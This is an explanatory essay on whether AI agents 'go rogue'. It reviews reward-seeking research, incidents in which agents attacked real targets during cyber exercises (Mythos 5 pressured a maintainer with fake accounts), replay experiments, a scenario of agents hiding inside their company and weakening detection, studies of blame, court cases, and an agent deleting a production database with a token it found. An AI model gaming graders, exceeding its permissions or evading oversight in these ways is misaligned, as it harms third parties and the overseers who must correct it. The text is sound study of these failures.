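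On questions of coding style, where neither choice is better, the gap in favour of the grader also tended to grow over four checkpoints, on average across 14 sets of tasks. The gaps between other parties, such as users and EU law, changed comparatively little. They should have grown too if the only cause were that later checkpoints are more capable and absorb the documents better. However, the trend was weak or uncertain on two of the four main sets of tasks, and the researchers do not know why.

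The method also identified models that other researchers had trained to reward hack. On one style choice, the average gap in favour of the grader was 33 percentage points for OpenAI's original gpt-oss-120b and 86 for a reward-hacking version. For the Chinese model Kimi K2.5, the gap rose only from 2 to 15. Højmark and colleagues also cite experiments in which training on overt reward hacking increased misbehaviour on unrelated prompts.

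The o3 result may not hold for other models. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026), a course project, repeated the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model whose makers publish copies from before and after this kind of training, and did not find the effect. A course project on a different model is not strong evidence against the original finding, and Olmo 3 may have had too little reinforcement learning, or too narrow a range of tasks, for the tendency to develop. But no one has reported this rise in any training run other than o3's, and outsiders cannot examine o3's checkpoints.

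### Why varied training may make it worse

*Physics of RL*, a post built around a simple mathematical model of reinforcement learning, hypothesizes that training on a wider range of tasks makes reward-seeking more likely. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues, sets out a framework for measuring which pressures make a trait more common during reinforcement learning, so that researchers can test such hypotheses quantitatively.

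Suppose, for example, that a developer has 10,000 practice runs and uses them all on one kind of task. A trick specific to that task can then improve over up to 10,000 runs, as many as a general habit of working out what the grader rewards. If the developer spreads the runs over 1,000 kinds of task, each specific trick gets only about ten runs, but the general habit can still improve over all 10,000.

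*Physics of RL* supports the hypothesis with simulations. It openly states their assumptions, which are that thinking about the grader brings some advantage in the average task and that the habit carries over between tasks at least as well as ordinary skills do. It also warns against taking the details seriously until somebody has measured these quantities in real models. A reader commented under the post that arithmetic also carries over between tasks and has nothing to do with seeking reward. Varied training should therefore strengthen useful general skills too, and the argument alone doesn't establish whether those skills or reward-seeking will grow faster.

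Even so, the hypothesis is awkward for developers, because they usually fix a model that has learned something too narrow by adding more varied examples. A self-driving car that has never encountered pedestrians away from crossings needs examples of them. More examples help much less with a model that has learned to satisfy its grader, because it will get full marks on every new task that the grader marks correctly. Developers can distinguish it from a model that does what they intended only by using tasks where the grader's verdict differs from their intention. If they train on those tasks with the faulty grader, they reward the model that satisfies the grader.

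## Whether AI agents "go rogue"

Much of the disagreement about recent incidents comes from people using the word "rogue" in different senses. Some would call a model rogue as soon as it optimizes for a high grade instead of what its developers intended, while others reserve the word for a machine that nobody can switch off.

### Four meanings of "rogue"

Suppose the welfare agency has an AI agent that collects payslips for disputed claims. In the mildest sense, the agent goes rogue if it acts outside its permissions, for example by opening a payroll database that the agency never meant it to use. The caseworker who asked for the payslips may still be happy with the result. In a second sense, the agent goes rogue if it acts against the user's wishes, for example by contacting employers after the caseworker told it not to.

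In a third sense, the agent has a stable aim of its own. Suppose it edits the log of its errors in every job, even when a clean log does not help it finish. Nobody gave it that aim, and clearer instructions about payslips would not remove it. In the strongest sense, the agent is beyond human control, so staff who discover what it is doing cannot stop it.

An incident can meet the first description without being close to meeting the last. An agent could also have an unwanted aim but stay within its permissions because it has not yet had a reason to break them. The agency would then see no warning in the agent's behaviour.

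"Misalignment" can mean different things when applied to an incident. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, defines alignment in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) as whether a model "reliably acts as intended", which includes respecting the limits it has been given. The agent that opened the payroll database was misaligned by this definition, even if it was only trying to find the payslips. Anthropic uses a narrower term, "agentic misalignment", for a model that acts on its own motivation against a user's instructions, for example by protecting another model.

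### The case against the word

In *The AIs Are Not Going Rogue*, written with Nobel Suhendra, Archer (2026) argues that the idea of a rogue AI contradicts itself. The feared machine pursues a harmless request so single-mindedly that it will deceive, blackmail or seize resources to complete it. Chess engines are that single-minded, but somebody fixed their goal in advance, and they only encounter legal positions. A system that acts in the wider world has to handle situations nobody planned for. People do this partly by asking whether their plan still makes sense, so Archer concludes that a truly general intelligence would also question an absurd command.

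Archer and Suhendra think that language models lack this ability. They call the models "plot extenders" because a model continues whatever story its instructions and earlier output have begun, and can't experience that story as absurd. They think that giving a model tools or a body doesn't change this, and that the recent incidents show the limits of the models' generality. They still regard those limits as a risk.

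This is a good argument against the idea of a machine that is brilliant at everything except judgement. It is less reassuring about existing machines, because an agent can break into a computer without fully general intelligence. If it competently follows a bad plot to the end, its lack of intentions doesn't reduce the harm to the victim.

Anika Collier Navaroli, in her Columbia Journalism Review column, compares the Hugging Face incident to a young relative getting onto a hotel's Wi-Fi after learning on an earlier holiday that the password was a surname and a room number. Nobody would say the child had escaped containment. Navaroli cites Associated Press guidance that AI systems "do not think, feel, want, or understand", and that journalists should explain what a system does, how well it works, who built it and whom it could affect. She worries that humanlike language draws attention away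 from the companies responsible.

She concedes more than she may intend with this comparison. She attributes the child's success to pattern recognition and "a ton of motivation", so an agent would also need something that works like motivation. The experiments on reward-seeking suggest that training could supply it.

People can reject the word "rogue" and still worry about AI. Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026) calls the word an unhelpful anthropomorphism that suits clickbait headlines, but also reports that increasingly concerned researchers want AI development to slow down. *AI going rogue?* (Bareis, Ackerl and Heil, 2025) reviews the assumptions behind warnings that AI could destroy humanity, and calls for less attention to the worst possible outcome and more to how institutions build AI into their work.

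### The case for taking it seriously

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that many of the OpenAI agents involved in July's attack on Hugging Face had tasks that were accidentally impossible. It also found that agents took part even though they recognised that the attack was out of scope.

Ajeya Cotra, one of the three investigators, gave her personal view of the incident in August 2026. She saw a jump in scale, cooperation, ambition and deceptiveness from the reward hacking of six months earlier, which typically involved one agent and one test. She argued that another jump of that size could lead agents to set up a hidden, lasting presence inside the company that runs them, and she expected them to be capable of this within about six months.

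In her scenario, the company keeps supplying computing power, developing newer models and handing over more of its work. The hidden agents recruit the newer models and weaken the systems that might detect them, until they control how the company builds its next AI. By then, governments and armed forces may depend on the same systems. Her six-month forecast covers only the ability to take the first step, not the takeover. She also thinks the agents in July made little effort to fool human investigators, so a later group that tried harder might leave no clear warning.

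Like Cotra, Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, and Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, have warned that AI could escape human control.

An agent that feels no resentment but treats oversight as an obstacle to a high score could be dangerous for the same reason as one that dislikes being watched. Greater skill would make either harder to stop. The least certain step is from cheating on a test to holding a plan that outlasts the test. Cotra's scenario depends on agents continuing to cooperate after an exercise ends, but agents that cooperate to pass the exercise have no obvious reason to continue.

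Navaroli could accept that training on a faulty measure leads agents to cheat, since people chose the measure and trained the models on it. The disagreement is about whether such training produces separate faults or an aim that carries over to new situations. Engineers can find and repair separate faults one at a time, but if the agent has such an aim, repairing one fault may only change how the agent pursues it.

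### Consistent and inconsistent failures

One way to look for a stable aim is to give a model the same task many times. A model with an unwanted aim should tend to fail in the same direction, while one that is merely unreliable should fail in different directions. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measure this by splitting a model's error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

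Bias here is a statistical term, unrelated to unfairness between groups. It is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one. Variance measures how widely the answers scatter around their own average. Suppose the correct weekly benefit is £100 and three agents each calculate it four times:

| | Answers | Average | Bias² | Variance | Share of error due to variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
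| Agent A | £130, £130, £130, £130 | £130 | 900 | 0 | 0% |
| Agent B | £70, £130, £70, £130 | £100 | 0 | 900 | 100% |
| Agent C | £100, £140, £100, £140 | £120 | 400 | 400 | 50% |

Agents A and B have the same total error, but A always overpays by £30, while B's errors have no consistent direction. Hägele and colleagues call the measure in the last column "error-incoherence". For multiple-choice questions they used a probability-based version of the calculation, and for programming tasks they compared which automatic tests each attempt passed.

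The researchers tested Anthropic's Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Alibaba's Qwen3 models, usually with at least 30 attempts at each question. The tasks included science questions, repairs to real software and questions about safety. In every setting, failures became less consistent as the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Harder questions take longer, so difficulty might have explained this result. To check, the researchers also split the attempts at each question into a shorter and a longer half. The longer half was markedly less consistent, though about as accurate.

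Model size had mixed effects. Larger Qwen3 models failed more consistently than smaller ones on easy questions and tended to fail less consistently on the hardest ones, though the latter trend was noisy. The researchers also trained small models to imitate a program that steps towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As these models grew, bias fell faster than variance, so they learned the right target sooner than they learned to approach it reliably. Hägele and colleagues conclude that failures of advanced AI on complex tasks are more likely to resemble industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

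The tested models date from 2025, and none of them was involved in the 2026 incidents. The measure is also a ratio, so it can rise even when a model improves. If agent C's bias² fell to 100 and its variance to 300, its total error would halve, but the share due to variance would rise from 50% to 75%.

A consistent failure doesn't prove that a system has an aim. Robodebt's averaging formula only did a division, yet it produced the same wrong debt every time it was given the same figures. Conversely, an agent with a stable aim might pursue it by a different route on each attempt, and so look erratic on a measure that compares the routes.

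Hägele and colleagues acknowledge another limit of their result. They divide bias into how far a model departs from its training objective and how far that objective departs from what people intended. They believe their tasks had no serious fault of the second kind. Where the objective is badly specified, they worry that the second part would come to dominate, because the other sources of error shrink as models become more capable. Their result therefore gives little reassurance about reward hacking, which they say deserves more research.

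### Tests that reached real targets

Several incidents in 2026 began with a mistake in the test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during exercises built by the same outside partner. Claude was told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the internet. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* concludes that the cause "was not a model deciding to break out". According to Forkast, Anthropic had already described the first case to come to light as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure.

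Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and used Claude to review the 9.2 million flagged. It found no other incident of similar severity. Serious cases therefore seem to be rare, but an earlier search had missed the fourth incident, and this one can't show what models in the other runs would have done with internet access.

Anthropic also looked for models that had broken out of their sandboxes, the enclosed environments in which it tests them. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports no case in recent internal evaluations of a model breaking through a working boundary to reach outside resources. Models did exploit configuration errors, but without compromising outside systems. This evidence fits the critics' account well, since the models exploited gaps that people had left open. It is less clear that a model that looks for gaps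 will keep finding only small ones.

The AISI incident is harder to explain as a configuration error. The institute ran one cybersecurity exercise 122 times with several models, and in ten of those runs an agent acted against real people or organisations, according to UK AISI's *Incident Report*. Claude Mythos 5 did so in nine of its 43 runs, as Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) records. In the worst case, it tried to get malicious code accepted into a real software project and used fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute says no real-world harm resulted.

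The institute had deliberately connected the models to the internet and turned off some safety filters. It had not told them to avoid the internet, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). The Record reports that the institute accepted that its design choices had enabled the behaviour "to some degree", but that it also saw signs of deception and had not expected anything so severe.

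Mythos 5 clearly went beyond its permission, and nobody at the institute wanted it to attack strangers. Staff contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it, so Mythos 5 was not beyond human control. It is less obvious whether Mythos 5 had a stable aim of its own, and the institute's researchers designed experiments that bear on this.

### Replaying the incident

During the exercise, Mythos 5 referred to the people it was attacking as "personas", so it might have mistaken them for characters in the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this explanation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* by replaying the run in a simulation with no internet connection.

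An agent on a long task periodically summarises its work and continues from the summary. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack, added evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise, and let the model continue. Separately, they asked the model directly whether an attack would harm a real person and whether an attack was within scope.

After about four additions to the summary, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that an attack would be harmful and out of scope. But even with 16 additions, it still went on with the attack in every run. If a mistaken belief had been the whole cause, correcting it should have reduced the attacks.

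The researchers then added a section explicitly forbidding attacks. The model still attacked in three of 25 runs, which is alarming after such a clear instruction. With so few runs, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 31%. Even so, the ban stopped most of the attacks, while evidence of harm had stopped none. This suggests the model was trying to finish its task and treated anything short of a ban as permission.

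Mythos 5 often had poor reasons for thinking the target was simulated. For example, it often inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained a file meant for an AI coding assistant, although many human programmers use such assistants. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 clearly invalid arguments, which Mythos 5 used more than any other model tested. All the invalid arguments they observed supported the conclusion that the target was simulated. Random errors would sometimes have supported the opposite conclusion, so this looks like what Hägele and colleagues call bias rather than variance.

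Järviniemi and colleagues call it "motivated reasoning", and think the likely motive was to complete the assigned task. They admit their evidence is indirect because they lacked information about how Anthropic trained the model. Their analysis also relies on the model's written reasoning, which may not show what caused its actions.

Mythos 5 was the worst case, but six of the seven models in these replays often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would harm real people. The result depends partly on how the question was worded. When the researchers asked just whether the maintainer was real, only three models showed a clear gap between their answers and their actions.

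The team also built 100 simulated exercises to test whether the original incident was a fluke. Mythos 5 attempted the final stage of an attack on an outsider in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, Opus 4.8 in 8% and GPT-5.6 Sol in 7%. Four other models did so in 1% of runs or fewer. One of them, GPT-5.5, never reached the final stage, but its written reasoning mostly cited practical obstacles. Opus 5 stopped mainly because it judged the attack harmful or out of scope. A more capable successor to GPT-5.5 might therefore attack more often, whereas greater capability alone would not remove Opus 5's reason for stopping.

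Opus 5's refusals are also a problem for Archer and Suhendra's explanation. In one run it called such an attack "categorically out of scope" and declined to continue, which looks much like questioning a plan. They could reply that the model was only extending a different plot, about a careful security tester. But if both attacking and refusing count as extending a plot, it is hard to see what behaviour could prove them wrong.

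The newer Anthropic models had low rates, but they also more often raised the possibility that they were in a test of alignment. Mythos 5 did so in only 2% of runs. The newer models may have become safer, or better at recognising such tests, and the experiment can't show which. By contrast, GPT-6 Astra's 32% may overstate what it would do to a real target, because in 89% of runs it stated that the results it was receiving were fabricated.

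### Misconduct beyond the task

In nearly all of these cases, the agent misbehaved to finish its task. *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, an Anthropic study from November 2025, instead attributes a model's misconduct to reward hacking. According to IBTimes UK's *Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward*, researchers trained an experimental model on real coding tasks used in the development of Claude. The model began to hide its intentions, cooperate with malicious actors and sabotage safety tools, although nobody had trained or instructed it to do so.

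A model can earn a point by cheating on a coding test, but it earns nothing by cooperating with a criminal on some other job, so a fault in that job doesn't explain the misconduct. The study is therefore better evidence than the incidents for the third meaning of "rogue". It shows that cheating in training can produce wider misconduct, but not how often ordinary training has this effect, because the model was experimental.

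### Telling a bad specification from an unwanted aim

A single incident rarely reveals whether the fault lies in the specification or in an aim the model has acquired, because both can lead to the same action. Researchers can learn more by changing the situation and running the agent again:

| Change | Expected result if the specification is at fault | Expected result if the model has a stable unwanted aim |
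|---|---|---|
| Add a clear ban, or an acceptable way to give up | The misconduct mostly stops | It continues, perhaps by another route |
| Give the model an unrelated task with sound instructions | The misconduct disappears | The model works towards the same end again |
| Make the misconduct interfere with the task | The model drops it | The model accepts a worse result on the task |
| Give the model reason to think nobody is checking | Little changes | The misconduct increases |

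The results of the first test mostly suggest that the problem lies in the specification. A ban stopped most of Mythos 5's attacks, although three in 25 still happened. GPT-5 cheated far less on impossible programming tasks when it could ask for a human, but Claude Opus 4.1's behavior changed much less when it had the same option.

On the second test, there is some evidence of an aim, though one far from a plan to escape human control. The late checkpoint of o3 followed its grader's supposed preferences in tasks as different as choosing a coding style and keeping a promise.

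The third test is informative because an agent that misbehaves only to finish its work has no reason to sacrifice that work, but none of the replays made the agent choose between misbehaving and finishing. The fourth is the hardest to interpret. A model that behaves well only when its situation looks like a test might be concealing an aim, or training might have taught it to be cautious around anything that resembles a test.

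The two explanations can also both be true, because a bad specification during training can produce an unwanted aim later. Suppose a developer trains an agent on 1,000 tasks, 100 of which, by mistake, cannot be completed without breaking a rule. The grader checks only whether the agent completed each task. An agent that always obeys the rules can score at most 900, while one that breaks them whenever it gets stuck can score 1,000. Training will favour the second agent, even though the developer did not intend to teach rule-breaking.

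The developer might later correct all 100 tasks and write better instructions. That would fix the specification, but the tendency would remain in the model's internal numbers until further training removed it. If the welfare agency then used the model to collect payslips, the model might break into the payroll database as soon as an employer failed to reply, even if the agency's instructions were clear.

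A tendency to break rules when stuck is still narrow, because it would have no effect on a task that went smoothly. A tendency to seek a grader's approval is broader, because the model's behavior can change with whatever it expects to score well. If the model also came to treat correction as a threat to its score, it would have a reason to resist further training. No incident described here shows that a model has done this, but Cotra's scenario requires something like it. To find out whether it has happened, developers would have to repair the faulty tasks, retrain the model, and then test it on work that doesn't resemble the repaired examples.

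## How descriptions of failure affect blame and public concern

Critics say that the word "rogue" is inaccurate, that it excuses the companies behind AI systems, and that it distracts people from the harms automated decisions already cause. Experiments can test the last two claims because they concern how people respond to what they read.

### Whom people blame

In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) gave British and American volunteers short stories about an AI system that hacks a bank. In the first story, a man called Henry Brown asks the system to "generate money quickly", and it decides by itself to break into hundreds of accounts. Fifty people rated how much each had caused the losses, on a scale from 0 to 100. The AI averaged 80 and Brown 42. They also blamed the AI more than Brown, 78 to 45.

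A second experiment, with about 160 people, varied how much Brown had left to the AI:

| Story | Causal role of Brown | Causal role of the AI | Blame for Brown | Blame for the AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brown tells the AI to get money by hacking the bank | 82 | 62 | 87 | 47 |
| Brown asks for money and the AI chooses to hack the bank | 51 | 80 | 50 | 74 |
| Brown mentions wanting campaign funds, and the AI chooses both to seek money and to hack the bank | 48 | 78 | 49 | 73 |

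The AI does the hacking in all three stories, but people held Brown more responsible when he had chosen the crime. In the last story, the AI starts seeking power without being asked, which is close to the popular idea of a rogue machine. Yet the ratings were almost the same as when it chose a criminal way to carry out a request.

Carro and Lagnado also reversed the roles. When the AI made the vague request for money and Brown chose to hack the bank, participants rated his causal role above 90 and the AI's below 30. Participants therefore judged a human who chose the crime more severely than an AI that made the same choice.

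None of these stories mentioned the company that built the AI. In another experiment, the story included a developer that had skipped proper security tests, and Brown went grocery shopping while the AI worked unsupervised. People rated the developer's causal role about as high as the AI's. Compared with the earlier experiment, ratings of the AI hardly changed but ratings of Brown fell, even though he now had a lapse of his own. The change may not be entirely due to the developer, because the second experiment used different volunteers, who were almost nine years older on average.

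The rating of Brown's causal role also fell, from 51 to 25, when the story split the AI into a language model that planned the hack and a separate tool that carried it out.

These results are evidence against the simplest version of the critics' claim, that people who blame the AI will excuse its maker. Participants rated each party separately, so they could hold both the AI and its maker responsible, and they did. The user, not the maker, was blamed less when the story included more parties. If people react to real incidents in the same way, a welfare agency that gives a harmless goal to an agent it bought might escape more blame than the company that sold it.

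However, participants read in the story that the developer had skipped its tests. A news report about an AI that "escaped" may not mention testing, and the experiment doesn't show whether readers would think of the developer unprompted.

### Changing the words or changing the facts

In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) changed the wording but not the facts. Their 815 American participants answered questions about AI before and after reading seven or eight pages of published material. Of these, 718 read neutral explanations of language models or recommendation systems, in either human-like or plainer language. The human-like version said that nobody fully understands how language models "think and make the decisions they do", while the plainer version referred to "the mechanisms behind them".

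To measure blame, the researchers described harms of varying seriousness and asked people to rank the user, the developer or deployer, and the AI by responsibility. In one of the milder examples, a restaurant's chatbot gives the wrong opening hours to a customer, who arrives to find the restaurant closed.

Hou and colleagues analysed the answers with Bayes factors, which compare how well the data fit an effect with how well they fit no effect. Unlike an ordinary significance test, this method can provide evidence that an effect is absent or very small. When both technologies were combined, the evidence favoured no effect of wording on 12 of 13 measures, including all three measures of responsibility. It was inconclusive on the other measure, which concerned whether AI would match human teachers.

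The remaining 97 people read articles warning of catastrophic dangers from AI. Afterwards they viewed AI's effect on society more negatively and had less confidence in safety testing, but they ranked the responsibility of users and developers much as before. The evidence for the drop in confidence is weaker, because the questions about safety testing differed before and after the reading.

The two studies are compatible because Carro and Lagnado changed what happened in the story, while Hou and colleagues changed how a text described the same thing. Suppose the welfare agency's agent opens a payroll database without permission. Hou and colleagues' results suggest that readers would assign responsibility in much the same way whether a newspaper wrote that the agent "decided to open" the database or that the software "opened" it. Carro and Lagnado's results suggest that readers would blame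 a caseworker more if the newspaper reported that the caseworker had ordered the agent to open it.

The studies don't divide perfectly, because Carro and Lagnado changed the wording along with the facts. Their AI "took the initiative" only in the stories where it chose the crime. One of the role-reversal stories calls the AI "rogue", and people still rated Brown's causal role higher than the AI's, at about 84 versus 56. But the AI in that story also explicitly tells Brown to hack the bank, so the effect of the word "rogue" can't be isolated from the ratings.

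Neither study compared descriptions of the same incident with and without the word "rogue", which is much stronger than "think". Hou and colleagues also caution that human-like language could affect people who encounter it repeatedly more than people who read it once.

The critics have a better case against reports that leave out what people did. An article that omits a company's decision to connect an agent to the internet leaves out the kind of fact that strongly affected the ratings of Brown. Replacing "rogue" with "malfunctioning" would not fix such an article unless the writer also said who set the agent's goal and permissions.

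### Whether warnings of catastrophe distract from present harms

The argument about distraction predates the incidents of 2026. A 2023 editorial in *Nature*, for example, argued that talk of an AI doomsday draws attention away from the risks AI already poses. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether this happens to individual readers in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people, most of them in the United States and the rest in Britain. Some participants read five headlines, with opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about present harms such as bias and misinformation, or about benefits, and a control group read nothing.

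The warnings of catastrophe made people rate AI as more capable of causing one, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale in the first and third experiments. The warnings did not lower ratings of AI's ability to cause present harms, and in the first experiment those ratings rose by 0.18 points.

The critics' best evidence comes from the second experiment, in which people who had read the warnings rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. After correction for the large number of hypotheses, this result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The larger third experiment found a difference of 0.11 points in the opposite direction, which could easily be chance. A small distraction effect is still possible, but Hoes and Gilardi did not find one consistently.

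In the third experiment, participants considered present harms more likely than catastrophe whichever headlines they had read. The University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* reports that people are "much more worried" about present risks. That fits the likelihood ratings, but participants thought the two kinds of harm would have about the same impact if they occurred. They also answered before AI agents had broken into real companies' systems, so people might now consider a loss of control more likely.

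Distraction could still happen among funders and legislators, whose behaviour Hoes and Gilardi's experiments did not measure. A survey participant can rate both kinds of harm highly, but a funder who moves £3 million of a £10 million AI research budget to catastrophic risks has £3 million less for studying welfare tools. Legislators also have limited time to divide between the two.

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) assess some of the critics' claims about these wider effects in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*. One claim is that warnings of extinction encourage investment in AI. Funding for generative AI, which produces text and images, grew almost eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion. But Swoboda and colleagues think the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation, since it would have increased both investment and worry. They add that more investment could also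 pay for work on present harms. Critics also claim that the warnings let technology executives dominate the debate, but Swoboda and colleagues reply that academics, politicians and campaigners also signed the best-known statement on extinction risk.

One of these researchers works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on catastrophic AI risks, but readers can check the reasoning. The researchers show that the critics have not established cause and effect, but they do not rule out that distraction occurs. The European Union adopted its rules on hiring and benefits software in 2024, a year after the extinction statement, so the debate did not prevent that law, though nobody knows whether the law would have been stronger without the debate. A proper test would have to follow grants, bills and enforcement over time, and compare places or periods with more and less talk of catastrophe.

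### How courts and regulators assign responsibility

Participants in an experiment can give most of the blame to an AI, but a court needs a person or company to pay the damages. After his grandmother died in 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. It told him he could buy a ticket and claim the discount afterwards. The airline's policy, on a page the chatbot had linked to, did not allow this, and Air Canada refused to pay. In the Canadian case that followed, the airline tried to distance itself from its own chatbot.

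In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's small-claims tribunal understood the airline to be suggesting that its chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and rejected it. It ruled that Air Canada was responsible for all the information on its website and had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. The airline had to pay about C$812, including interest and fees. The decision doesn't bind other courts.

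*Mobley v. Workday* raises the harder question of what happens when one company builds the software and others use it. Workday sells software that employers use to screen job applicants. Derek Mobley sued in 2023, alleging that the software discriminated against him because he is Black, over 40 and disabled (WSB-TV, *Workday faces lawsuit over AI bias in job application screenings*, 2026). He says it blocked him from more than 100 jobs before employers had considered him (Hale, *Workday accused of AI bias in job screening, faces California lawsuit*, 2026).

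Workday argued that the employers made the hiring decisions. In 2024 a federal judge let the case proceed on the theory that Workday was the employers' agent, because the employers had allegedly delegated part of their screening to it. "Agent" here has its older legal meaning of someone who acts on another's behalf, and it refers to the company, not the software. In 2025 the court gave preliminary approval for other applicants aged 40 and over to join the age-discrimination claim.

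In the latest ruling, in June 2026, the court decided that Workday must also face claims under California law (Claims Journal, *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools*, 2026). The judge relied on the company being headquartered in the state, according to Law360's *Workday Can't Knock Calif. Law Claims Out Of AI Bias Suit*. These rulings let the claims proceed but do not decide whether the software discriminated.

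Moffatt had to prove only that the airline had been careless, not that anyone meant to mislead him. The central claims against Workday likewise concern the effects of its software, not the company's motives. By contrast, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, an American hacking law, requires a person to "intentionally access" a computer, according to Senate testimony by the law professor Paul Ohm, reported in Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC*.

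Suppose the welfare agency's agent breaks into an employer's payroll system. The agency asked only for payslips, the developer didn't know about the break-in, and the agent isn't a legal person. Gabriel Weil, another law professor, warned that existing law might hold nobody liable when an agent does something that would be criminal if a person did it (reported in Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*). Carro and Lagnado's participants gave the AI most of the blame in stories like this, where it had chosen the crime itself. Prosecutors would also find it hardest in these cases to prove that a human intended the crime.

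Members of Congress have proposed different standards for when developers should be liable. According to Stanciuc, a bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy would make developers liable if they failed to put reasonable limits on their models' hacking skills. A draft from Representative Lori Trahan would make developers responsible for harm even if they had taken reasonable care. A developer that had tested its agent thoroughly might escape liability under the first proposal but not under the second.

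### The Federal Trade Commission's position

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection law, argues that existing law already covers much of this. In September 2026 its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said he would resist the idea that agents "have wills and desires of their own" (Bolt, 2026, *The FTC Chairman Issues a Warning to AI Companies About 'Rogue' AI*). He said companies had announced that their agents broke loose, but the records would show that "they were instructed to go do things and they did it". Zweifel-Keegan reports that Ferguson sees humanlike language as an attempt to shield companies from liability. The FTC has opened an investigation into OpenAI, Anthropic and METR, a group that evaluates AI models.

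Ferguson's account of the facts doesn't fit every incident. When researchers replayed the UK AI Security Institute's exercise, Claude Mythos 5 sometimes attacked even though they had explicitly forbidden it. His legal conclusion can still hold, because a company can be careless in giving an agent internet access even if it never told the agent to attack anyone.

His hammer comparison raises a different problem. He said that "the man who wielded the hammer ought to suffer the consequences of his conduct," but a hammer's maker and its user are usually different people. That distinction hardly matters in many of the recent incidents, because the developers were running the agents themselves. But if the welfare agency rented an agent from a developer, the comparison, taken literally, would make the agency responsible, whereas Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress that "the creators"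 should be liable for what they build.

Ferguson has been reluctant to penalise toolmakers before. In 2024, as an FTC commissioner, he opposed action against Rytr, whose AI writing tool could produce fake customer reviews. He argued that punishing a developer because other people might misuse a general-purpose tool stretched the agency's powers. In 2025, when he was chairman, the FTC cancelled its order against Rytr.

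### The moral crumple zone

Blame can fall on someone with much less power than the developer or the organisation using the system. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that the nearest human operator can take the blame for a failure over which they had limited control, which protects the reputation of the technology and its maker. She calls this operator a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

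One of her examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Its autopilot disconnected and suddenly returned control to pilots who had little practice flying by hand at that altitude. They made serious mistakes, but the automation had also shaped the situation they were in.

The prosecution after Uber's fatal crash in Arizona fits this description. The car's software was not designed to expect pedestrians away from crossings, but in March 2019 a county prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against the company. The following year a grand jury indicted the operator, Rafaela Vasquez, for negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of supervised probation. Uber settled privately with members of the victim's family.

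Elish's idea applies even if Vasquez was at fault. Her job was to watch the road, and federal investigators found that she had been looking at her phone. But Uber had one person watch for rare failures, hour after hour, in a car that usually drove itself. Experiments on automation had shown for decades that people do this badly. A prosecutor can also prove one person's inattention more easily than the criminal responsibility of a company whose engineers and managers each made a small part of the decision.

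By contrast, Carro and Lagnado's participants rated the causal role of a developer that had skipped its tests higher than that of Brown, an ordinary customer who had left his AI unsupervised. The comparison with the Uber crash is loose, because nobody had hired Brown to prevent accidents. But the participants knew about the developer's decisions from the start, while the public's first view of the Uber crash was police video of the operator looking down.

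## What each explanation tells designers to do

After a failure, an engineer who thinks the agent had too much access will make different changes from one who thinks the model has learned to ignore rules. Deciding whom to blame doesn't settle how to prevent the next failure. An April 2026 incident is a good test case because the customer and its cloud provider both published detailed accounts.

### The deletion at PocketOS

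PocketOS makes software that car rental businesses use for reservations, payments and customer records. On 24 April the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the production database that the firm's customers depended on. The fullest first-hand account is *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, which the firm's founder, Jer Crane, posted the next day.

The agent was doing routine work in a staging environment, a copy of the system for testing changes, when a credential failed. It looked for another way in and found an access token, which works like a password for software, in a file unrelated to its task. Crane's firm had created the token to add and remove web domains, but it could also be used to delete data. The agent used it to send a single command to Railway, the cloud provider, and in nine seconds deleted the storage volume that held the production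 database.

The next morning, people arrived to collect cars from rental businesses that had no record of their bookings. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup and helped the businesses rebuild the missing reservations from payment records, calendars and emails. Euronews (2026) reports an outage of more than 30 hours. Railway then recovered the data. Crane announced the recovery on 27 April in a message reproduced by Tom's Hardware.

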